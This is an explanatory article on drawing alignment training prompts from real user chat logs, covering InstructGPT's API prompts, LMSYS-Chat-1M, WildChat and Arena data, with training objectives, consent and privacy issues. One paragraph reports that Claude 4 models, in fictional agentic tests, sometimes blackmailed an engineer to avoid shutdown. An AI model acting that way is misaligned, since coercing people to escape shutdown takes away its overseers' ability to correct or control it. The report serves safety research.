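# Real User Conversation Logs as a Source of Alignment Training Prompts

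## What training prompts do and where real ones come from

A training prompt is text that a developer gives a language model during training. A person or a model writes a response, and the developer uses it to change how the model being trained behaves. Alignment training, which aims to make a model helpful, honest and unlikely to do harm, uses a large number of prompts. Some come from the many requests people have already typed to chatbots. Developers take these from their own products' logs or from public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

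Prompts of this kind are used after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training consists of the later stages that turn this model into an assistant. Recipes vary a good deal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three main steps in OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whereas *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage pipeline at Amazon. Most recipes combine supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which differ in who writes the response.

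### Who writes the response

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer supplies both the prompt and a response worth imitating, which a person or another model has written. Training raises the probability that the model would produce that response. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

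where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The sum runs over the response only. The model reads the prompt but gets no credit for predicting it, a practice that engineers call masking. In the Amazon recipe, masking everything except the assistant's own text left about 27 billion of 44.5 billion tokens for the model to learn from. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's book, suggests that around a million prompts are enough at this stage to prepare a model for the rest of post-training.

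Preference tuning needs two responses to the same prompt and a mark showing which is better. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the data for the most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), as triplets of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a less-preferred one $y^-$. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

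Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from $y^-$ towards $y^+$. The same prompt $x$ appears in all four places, so the loss compares two responses to the same request. The preferred response need not be correct. As Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternative the annotator saw.

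In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies only the prompt. The model writes the responses, often several per prompt (the Amazon team drew 16 in some stages), and each gets a score. For mathematics problems or code, the score can come from an automatic check. For open-ended requests, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

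RL theorists call the model a policy, which is where the terms on-policy and off-policy come from. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from a person, another model or an older version of the same model. SFT is normally off-policy and RL normally on-policy, while preference tuning can be either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around this distinction. They argue that off-policy text can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce unaided, and that on-policy text lets training correct the mistakes the model actually makes. The usage is looser for preference data, where Lambert counts a pair of responses as on-policy if they come from the current family of models.

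### Why the prompt pool matters

The prompt pool is the whole collection from which a developer draws training prompts. Its effect is easiest to see in the objective of RL, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big].$$

In words: draw a prompt $x$ from the pool $D$, let the model write a response $y$, and score the pair with $r(x,y)$. $J$ is the average score over many such draws. Writing the average out as a sum shows what the pool does:

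$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of draws that go to prompt $x$. Now take a request $x^*$ that is not in the pool, so that $D(x^*) = 0$. Its term vanishes. A model that answers $x^*$ superbly and a model that answers it atrociously get the same $J$, and no part of any update comes from how the model handled it.

Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, and Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, both write this penalty as an average over the same $D$. So the penalty does not directly limit the model's drift on $x^*$ either.

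The model's behaviour on $x^*$ still changes during training, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. An update that improves replies about tenancy law may also improve replies about employment law, or make them overconfident. This carry-over is called generalisation, and it is the only way training affects replies to requests outside the pool. The same is true of SFT and preference tuning, which also average a loss over the prompts in a pool.

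Coverage is how much of the range of requests a deployed model will receive has a close match in the pool. Requiring exact matches would exclude almost every request, since people rarely type the same thing twice. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from the observation that existing methods perform worse when later tasks differ significantly from the data used in tuning.

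In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a gap in Anthropic's alignment data. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of this data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. In fictional test scenarios where the model had tools and could act by itself, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team now thinks the gap was largely responsible. They also found that training on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma improved the model's conduct when it faced a dilemma of its own. A gap in the training prompts therefore does not guarantee bad behaviour, but it leaves the developer relying on good behaviour to carry over to situations the model was not directly trained on.

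### What a chat log contains

In an invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord is keeping the whole deposit over a few scuff marks, and asks whether that is allowed. The chatbot explains the difference between damage and ordinary wear. The tenant writes back, "ok write him a letter, not too angry". The chatbot drafts one, and the tenant clicks the thumbs-down button and leaves.

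The tenant's first message is the opening prompt, and the explanation and the letter are responses. The request for a letter is the next user message after the explanation. It reacts to the explanation and asks for something more. The conversation so far is everything the model is given before it responds, so for the letter it includes the opening prompt, the explanation and the request. The thumbs-down is a rating of the letter.

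A developer who only wants prompts can take two from this log: the opening prompt, and the conversation up to the letter. The second prompt has to include the old explanation because the tenant's request makes little sense without it, but the model only reads that explanation as context and does not learn to imitate it. The developer discards the letter and the thumbs-down. Lambert notes that this unrolling can turn a long conversation into many training prompts, and that it requires care to avoid biasing the data. Without some correction, a person who chats for forty turns is counted forty times.

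Logged responses are discarded in SFT because imitating them would teach the new model to write like the old one, including its errors and needless refusals, when a stronger model or a careful annotator could write better responses. On-policy RL can't use them as responses to score, because the objective averages over responses from the current model. Users' ratings of the old responses don't apply to the new ones either. In their last stage, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of responses, and used neither the responses nor the annotators' choices for training. Their own model wrote new responses to the prompts, and a reward model scored them.

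Replacing a logged response with a fresh one loses the user's reaction to the original. The tenant asked for a letter that was "not too angry" and disliked the result, which is evidence about what this person wanted. Many products collect such reactions deliberately, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two responses side by side. According to Lambert, whether developers use these reactions for training or only to compare models depends on the application.

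### Other places to get prompts

The simplest alternative is to pay people to write prompts. A developer can then order exactly what the pool lacks, such as hard chemistry problems, but this is expensive and slow. Lambert says developers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead, and puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

Academic task collections such as FLAN and Natural Instructions recast existing language-research datasets, for tasks such as translation and summarising, as instructions in a common format. They offer a wide range of tasks at little cost, but people seldom talk to a chatbot the way these prompts are written. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that a model trained on public instruction datasets did worse on requests from OpenAI's users than OpenAI's own supervised model did.

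Red-team prompts come from testers who set out to provoke harmful behaviour. They include many dangerous requests that are rare in ordinary conversation, but they cover only what the testers think to try. Aiming training too closely at a failure that testers have already found is also risky. Kutasov and colleagues think that training on scenarios built to resemble their blackmail test was likely to fix the symptom narrowly and leave the underlying problem.

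Synthetic prompts, which a model writes, are the strongest alternative to real ones. They are cheap to produce, and a developer can aim them at any gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists them among the company's training materials, partly to fill areas where data is sparse and partly for privacy. Ye and colleagues have a model keep writing new prompts as training proceeds, arguing that any fixed pool limits what the model can learn. But models do not write much like users. Real messages are briefer and more informal than a strong model's imitations of them, according to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), and *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that a set of synthetic conversations formed dense clusters, while real ones were more spread out.

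Real prompts show what people ask, in their own words and in roughly the proportions in which they ask it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* holds that the best prompts are those closest to the tasks a model will later face. But real prompts are also repetitive. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users sampled evenly from WildChat were not necessarily more varied than those in recent synthetic datasets, partly because so many of them talked only about coding. It also found WildChat large enough for researchers to pick out a more varied subset, so a developer with real logs still has to select which ones to use.

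### Where real prompts come from

A developer's deployment traffic, the conversations people have with its released product, is the closest match to the prompts its next model will receive. New conversations also keep the data current as users' habits change. However, outsiders cannot inspect this traffic, and a developer that has not released a product has none.

Public corpora are one source of real prompts. WildChat holds about a million conversations from people who let their chats be logged in exchange for free access to a chatbot, and LMSYS-Chat-1M holds another million from a site where visitors try out and compare models. Anyone can train on these corpora and check how others used them. Their users don't represent the general public. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) cautions that WildChat probably leans towards people interested in technology, because its chatbot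 was hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

People also share logs voluntarily. ShareGPT, the best-known collection of this type, grew out of a tool for posting ChatGPT conversations online. Because users chose which conversations to post, their consent to publication is clearer, but the sample is less representative. People presumably post the chats they are happy to show, which is consistent with what Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *WildChat*: a much smaller share of user messages was toxic in ShareGPT than in either of the big corpora.

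### What real prompts cost

The first problem is consent, because the tenant wanted a letter and wasn't thinking about training a model. Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use the conversation only if the tenant agrees. Under an opt-out rule, it may do so unless the tenant objects, which puts the burden on people who may never have opened the settings page. OpenAI lets users opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations help improve its models. The log also describes the landlord's conduct, but the landlord can't opt out.

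A person who agrees to training can still be harmed if their private information leaks. A letter about a deposit is likely to contain names, an address and perhaps a bank account number. Software can find and delete much of this personally identifiable information (PII), but the details of a dispute may still identify the people in it after their names are removed.

Filtering the prompt pool can also reduce coverage. Developers often run a toxicity filter, a classifier that flags sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe text, and drop the requests it flags. This sets $D(x)$ to zero for those requests in the objective. They may well include messages from people who are threatening a neighbour or thinking of suicide. The model's behaviour then depends on generalisation from other prompts for requests where a bad answer could do the most harm.

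Finally, deployment traffic depends on the deployed model, although the formula for $J$ treats $D$ as fixed. A released model attracts some users and drives others away, and those who stay learn what it does well and ask for more of that. Their conversations then shape the next model, creating a feedback loop. If the tenant gives up on the chatbot after one bad letter, the next pool has one fewer request for a letter, and the developer has slightly less data for correcting the fault.

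## InstructGPT and the prompts of OpenAI's API customers, 2022

The practice of aligning a general-purpose model on its customers' prompts goes back largely to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by post-training the pretrained model GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send prompts to the model and get responses back. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built a prompt pool from this traffic. InstructGPT became the API's default in January 2022. OpenAI described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

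### Which traffic OpenAI used

The API received prompts in two ways. In production, a customer's app sent them, often on behalf of its users. In the Playground, a web page run by OpenAI, customers typed prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues trained only on Playground prompts that customers had sent to an early version of InstructGPT.

OpenAI left production data out because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. Every time a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, a pop-up warned that OpenAI could use the prompts to train later models. The company also posted a notice in its Slack channel for developers. People using a customer's app would have seen neither. A warning is weaker than an opt-in rule because a customer who dismisses it keeps contributing prompts.

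Excluding production data also reduced the pool's coverage somewhat. Developers use the Playground to try out ideas, so the pool contained what developers were testing. It included the public's requests only where a developer had pasted or imitated them.

### Starting without any traffic

At first, OpenAI's API customers rarely wrote plain instructions, so there were few suitable prompts to collect. Because GPT-3 continues text, customers had learned to write the beginning of the text they wanted. Someone who wanted baby names might start a numbered list, fill in Alfred and Theo, and leave the third line blank. Plain instructions were likely to stay rare until customers had a model that followed them.

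OpenAI had its labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the labellers were told to keep varied. Others had an instruction and several worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of a tweet followed by tweets with the right answers. The rest were based on uses that companies had described in their applications to the API's waitlist. To protect the applicants, a separate labeller first reduced the applications to vague tasks without identifying details.

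OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material with supervised fine-tuning and released it to API customers in January 2021. The instructions those customers typed became most of the prompt pool for later versions.

### Preparing the pool

Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. Developers often test a template by repeating the same instruction with a different text after it. For example, a hypothetical customer who pastes 300 reviews under "Summarise this hotel review in one sentence" would send 300 prompts that all make the same kind of request. Comparing openings catches these prompts and takes little computation, but it misses templates that put the text before the instruction, such as an article followed by "Tl;dr:".

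They also limited each user to 200 prompts. If user $i$ has sent $n_i$ prompts and the cap is $c$, that user's share of the pool is

$$s_i = \frac{\min(n_i, c)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, c)}.$$

Suppose one user has sent 10,000 prompts and 100 others have sent 50 each. Capping each user at 200 prompts shrinks the pool from 15,000 prompts to 5,200. The heavy user's share falls from 67% to about 4%, and each other user's share rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Because the RL objective averages over the pool, these shares are also the users' weights in training.

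In this example, the cap discards 9,800 real prompts. It also makes the pool less representative of the traffic if the heavy user keeps sending two thirds of it. A capped pool is closer to a survey of customers than to a sample of requests, and a developer has to decide which the model should serve. The InstructGPT team wanted diverse use cases. Most of their customers were far below the limit, and those in the RL training set contributed an average of six prompts each.

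The paper's main text gives the cap as 200 prompts per user ID, but an appendix gives it as roughly 200 per organisation. A company with twenty accounts could contribute 4,000 prompts under the first version and about 200 under the second.

The team split the data into training, validation and test sets by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in more than one set. A customer's prompts tend to resemble each other even after deduplication. If half of a law firm's contract summaries were in the training set and half in the test set, the model might score well on the test only because it had learned that firm's contracts.

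The last step was to filter the training prompts for personally identifiable information (PII), and the accounts of this step also differ. Ouyang and colleagues write in their appendix that they filtered out prompts containing PII, whereas OpenAI wrote in its announcement that human annotators removed the personal details from prompts before adding them to the training set. Filtering out whole prompts would make letters and CVs scarce in the training set, because they often contain personal details. Deleting only the details keeps the request, but somebody has to read it first. Either method can miss some PII.

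### The three training sets

InstructGPT's training had three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied only 11% of the SFT prompts. The labellers' share was large partly because the team turned each instruction with $K$ worked examples into $K$ prompts. Each prompt showed $K-1$ of the examples and asked for the answer to the remaining one.

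Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for RL. The team ran 256,000 rounds of RL, each with one prompt and one response, and used each prompt about eight times.

### What customers asked for

Labellers sorted the customیرs' prompts in the reward-model dataset by use. Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. Summarising, classifying, answering questions about a given text and extracting information from one together made up about 12%.

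The median customer prompt in the SFT data was 67 tokens long, compared with 324 for labellers' prompts, many of which included worked examples. Labellers marked 6.9% of the prompts in the reward-model training set as sensitive, but only 0.9% in the SFT set, most of which they had written themselves. This difference would make sense if people paid to write prompts avoid awkward subjects, but the team changed its labelling categories during the project, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

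The pool was almost entirely in English. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in the pool. The team saw this as promising evidence of generalisation but did not measure it. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

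InstructGPT also failed to generalise to questions with false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepted such premises because few training prompts contained them. They suggested having people write prompts designed to expose the model's mistakes, since ordinary traffic had not supplied enough such prompts.

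### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. This doesn't show how much the customers' prompts contributed, because GPT-3 had received no post-training. A comparison with models tuned on two academic task collections, FLAN and T0, is more informative. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each. For each collection, they kept the version that InstructGPT's reward model scored highest, which should have helped those models in the comparison.

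OpenAI then compared each model with its SFT model on prompts from API customers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. They preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79%.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the tasks. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thinks academic datasets cannot easily match the variety of real users' requests.

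The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of realistic prompts. Unlike the FLAN and T0 models, InstructGPT was trained using RL with a reward model based on labellers' rankings. Its SFT responses also came from a different source, labellers working under OpenAI's instructions, and labellers from the same team did most of the judging. A model trained on the short answers typical of academic datasets would probably seem curt to them, whatever prompts were used in its training.

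The SFT model is a fairer comparison with the two academic models, since it too had only learned to imitate given responses. It beat both using about 13,000 prompts, compared with their million. But labellers had written 89% of those 13,000 prompts, so the result is stronger evidence for careful prompts and responses than for real user prompts. The later stages added tens of thousands of customer prompts, but they also introduced the reward model and RL, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

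The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, so InstructGPT had no advantage from having seen a particular customer's requests. But these customers were still using the same product and writing prompts for InstructGPT models. The test was therefore a good way to compare how well the models served OpenAI's customers, but not how good they were overall.

RL on customers' prompts alone made the model perform worse than GPT-3 on several academic benchmarks, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the RL stage.

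The team could have isolated the value of real prompts by asking the same labellers to answer equal numbers of FLAN prompts and customer prompts, then training a copy of GPT-3 on each set of answers in the same way. Without such an experiment, the best evidence for real prompts is the tally of what customers asked for, which shows that the academic collections concentrated on a small share of those requests.

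### Whose requests define the target

In a section on whom the model was aligned to, Ouyang and colleagues reject the idea that they had captured "human values". The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and resolved unclear cases for them, so the model also reflects the researchers' preferences.

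Customers influenced the model through $D(x)$, the mix of requests in the RL objective, while the labellers and researchers determined $r(x,y)$, the standard for a good response. A customer who asked for a sales email gave sales emails more weight in training but did not decide what a good one looked like. The labellers judged the email without knowing how the customer meant to use it, and could misread what the customer wanted.

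Customers' interests can also conflict with those of the people who use their apps. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. The team took prompts only from the Playground, so it collected them from customers and rarely from the people who used the customers' apps.

The customers also didn't represent everyone who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waitlist. The waitlist began with OpenAI's own employees, so it was skewed towards people they knew. The per-user cap balances influence among the customers in the pool, but it doesn't correct for who was left out.

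The team did not claim that its customers, labellers or researchers were the right source of preferences, and it thought that no single model could satisfy everyone. It raised the option of building models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Someone would still have to decide which groups get a model and how to protect the people it affects.

### What OpenAI does with API data now

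OpenAI has since changed its rule for API customers and, according to its developer documentation, has not trained on their API data since 1 March 2023 unless they opt in. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, only an owner of the customer's organisation can turn sharing on. The owner can let staff submit individual Playground conversations by clicking a thumbs-down button, or can share everything that chosen projects send and receive. Some customers who share their traffic get free daily usage of up to a million tokens on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones.

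The second option can include production traffic, which the InstructGPT team had avoided because consent was harder to get. OpenAI now has the customer confirm that it has the permissions needed to share the data, so the customer is responsible for getting any permission needed from its app's users.

Anthropic also treats businesses and consumers differently. The changes in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) apply to its consumer plans but not to its API. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* sets out an opt-out rule for personal ChatGPT accounts, the reverse of the default for OpenAI's API.

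## LMSYS-Chat-1M and prompts from a model comparison site

Few universities can afford to run a chatbot that attracts enough people to produce useful logs. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, attracted users by offering free access to 25 language models on one website. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of the resulting conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The number of IP addresses only roughly indicates the number of users, since people in an office may share one address and a phone may use several.

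### How the site works

The site offered a demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ShareGPT conversations, and a comparison service called Chatbot Arena. Visitors could chat with a single model, pick two to compare, or start a battle. In a battle, two randomly chosen, anonymous models answered the same prompt, and the visitor voted for the better answer or declared a tie.

The votes feed a public leaderboard. The site gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, choosing the strengths that best fit all the votes under the rule

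$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three out of four battles. Zheng and colleagues published new rankings regularly to keep visitors interested, so the leaderboard also helped them collect prompts.

The corpus includes conversations from all three modes but leaves out the votes. Vicuna was the default model, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Most of the logged responses therefore came from fairly weak models. Zheng and colleagues still thought the prompts were valuable because other models could generate new answers to them.

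### What visitors agree to

Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed the group to release their conversations. This is a weak opt-in, since anyone who refused could not use the site.

As with InstructGPT, accounts differ on how personal details were handled. Zheng and colleagues say they did their best to remove conversations containing PII. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) says instead that the corpus masks words that could identify someone. The LMSYS team kept unsafe conversations for safety research and labelled them with OpenAI's toxicity filter, which flagged about 5%.

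Ma and colleagues say the licence permits academic and commercial use. They still discarded the logged responses, partly because companies such as OpenAI restrict using their models' outputs to build other models. A developer may therefore be free to train on a visitor's prompt but not on the logged response.

The site later became LMArena and is now Arena, run by a company of the same name. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last revised in February 2026, users grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to their inputs, which both Arena and the model providers may use to improve their technology. Under the *Privacy Policy*, the company may also publish these inputs. The choices the policy lists for all users cover matters such as marketing emails and cookies, but do not include opting out of model development.

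LMArena has told visitors that their prompts and votes are anonymous, although a prompt with no account attached can still contain a name and address. The terms forbid users to enter personal information. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that the company also runs software to remove sensitive data before sharing conversations. A developer that serves its own model presumably receives the prompt before this removal, because its servers have to answer it.

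### What visitors ask

To identify the corpus's topics, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100,000 English conversations and dropped very short and very long prompts. They converted each remaining prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the vectors into 20 clusters. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each cluster.

Five clusters concerned coding and software, and the team reports that these held most of the questions. Three concerned unsafe topics. Two others contained many prompts built on the same template, which the team suspects someone submitted in bulk with a script. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, so the corpus also contains many requests meant to test a chatbot.

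In July 2025, LMArena (2025) released a more recent set of about 140,000 conversations with votes, collected since April. The conversations span more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English, and the site classifies about a third of the prompts as hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the data under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution.

A 2025 redesign of the site complicates the use of these logs. After voting, a visitor can now ask a follow-up question, which goes to two new models along with the winning answer from the previous round. A prompt taken from the middle of a session may therefore contain answers by several models. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds, and one session had 118 votes. LMArena counted only the first vote of each session when it analyzed topics and languages, so that visitors with long sessions would not dominate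 the results, much as OpenAI had capped the number of prompts per customer.

### The 2023 training experiment

Zheng and colleagues tested whether their logs could train a good assistant. They used SFT to train Llama-2 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, to imitate the logged answers in each of two subsets of the conversations. "HighQuality" contained 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. "Upvote" contained 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen using visitors' votes.

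LMSYS-Chat-1M compared the results with Vicuna, which had the same base model but was trained on ShareGPT conversations. The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, before fine-tuning | – | 42.4 | 3.95 |
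| Upvote-7B | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |

The HighQuality model came close to Vicuna with less than a tenth as much training text. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M were about as good as ShareGPT's. They blamed the Upvote model's lower scores on the quality of the open models' answers.

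Both conclusions are reasonable guesses, but the three training sets differ in prompts, answers and size, so we can't tell from the scores how much each difference matters. The MT-Bench gaps are also small. HighQuality trails Vicuna by 0.14, which the team calls slight, and leads Upvote by 0.17. When Ma and colleagues later tested each of their own models five times on MT-Bench, the scores typically varied by about 0.1 between runs.

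### New answers to old prompts

Zheng and colleagues suggested that prompts carefully selected from the whole corpus, paired with new high-quality answers, could make a good training set. Ma and colleagues tried a version of this. They excluded conversations flagged as toxic and took only the first user message from each of the remaining 732,392. Removing duplicates cut these by 38%, to 453,889 prompts. They then had two newer open models, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B, write new answers.

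A Llama-3.1 8B model trained on the original answers scored 4.15 on MT-Bench, even though another model had picked the best available answer to each prompt. Training on new answers from Llama-3.1-405B raised the score to 6.82. Both sets of prompts came from the same corpus, so most of this gain must come from the answers.

To judge the prompts themselves, the team compared them with Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets made by giving a chatbot only the formatting that precedes a user's message and having it fill in a plausible prompt. With 49,052 examples in each set and all answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the real prompts led to a score of 6.20 and Magpie's to 5.61. With 200,000 examples in each set and all answers from Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

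This test is much better controlled than the one in 2023, because both sides have the same number of examples and the same source of answers. But the advantage of real prompts did not hold for every model. In a comparison of full datasets, OLMo-2 13B did better overall with a multi-turn version of Magpie than with the dataset from Ma and colleagues. Their dataset kept only the opening messages of conversations, and the model did better with it on the first turn but worse on the second.

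### Benchmark questions in the logs

Zheng and colleagues warned that their corpus might contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench. People who like testing chatbots may well paste in published test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well on them without becoming more capable in general, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination.

If the real prompts include some MT-Bench questions, the model trained on them was trained on part of the test, which could affect the comparison with Magpie. Such contamination is less likely to explain the jump from 4.15 to 6.82, since the lower-scoring model was trained on the same corpus of prompts.

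Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and reports that fewer than 1% of prompts appear in popular benchmarks. A developer needs to know what share of a benchmark appears in the logs, which this figure doesn't measure. Even if all 80 MT-Bench questions appeared in a pool of a million prompts, they would make up just 0.008% of it. The usual remedy is to search the prompt pool for each benchmark's questions and delete the matches before training.

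### Training on Arena data

Deleting known test questions doesn't help when the test draws on the same stream of visitors as the training data. Singh, Nan and colleagues measured how much a model gains from such data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Many of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models in the Arena and was unhappy with how rarely they appeared there.

They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each on about 166,000 examples. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training sets. The rest came from Cohere's own supervised fine-tuning data, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

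The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts written by Arena visitors. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better answer to each prompt. The team also ran MMLU to see whether any gains carried over to a test unrelated to the Arena.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
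| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefits of Arena data do not generalise broadly. They think their estimate of the gain is conservative, because they did not tune the training and larger companies have more Arena data.

Arena objected that the experiment does not show how models perform on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a model as judge, while people on the Arena vote on fresh prompts. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's human rankings. But a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters, so the operators are right that the 112% figure should not be read as a gain on the live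 site.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with real prompts from elsewhere. Without a fourth model trained on a source such as WildChat, it can't show whether the gain came from Arena data in particular or from real conversations in general. Adding Arena data also meant removing some multilingual, mathematical and coding material, and that removal alone may have improved results on a test of English chat.

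### How often prompts repeat

Some Arena prompts repeat, although a constant supply of new questions is supposed to make the site hard to prepare for. Singh and colleagues analyzed 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the data by about 20% on average. They found that 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when very close paraphrases were included.

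Arena's own analysis found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. It used a looser definition of similarity, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Many repeats were harmless, such as greetings or the same person trying one prompt on several pairs of models. Others were favourite trick questions that visitors tended to ask when a new model came out, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

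Repetition on this scale is unlikely to explain most of the gain in the training experiment. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had close matches in the training data, winning all of them would add at most 9 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 26. The rest would have to come from learning to give answers the judge liked to the kinds of requests Arena visitors make.

### Who receives the logs

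Anyone can download the public releases, but some developers get far more data. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. When a third party hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on the public data or ask the site for 20% of the conversations involving the model.

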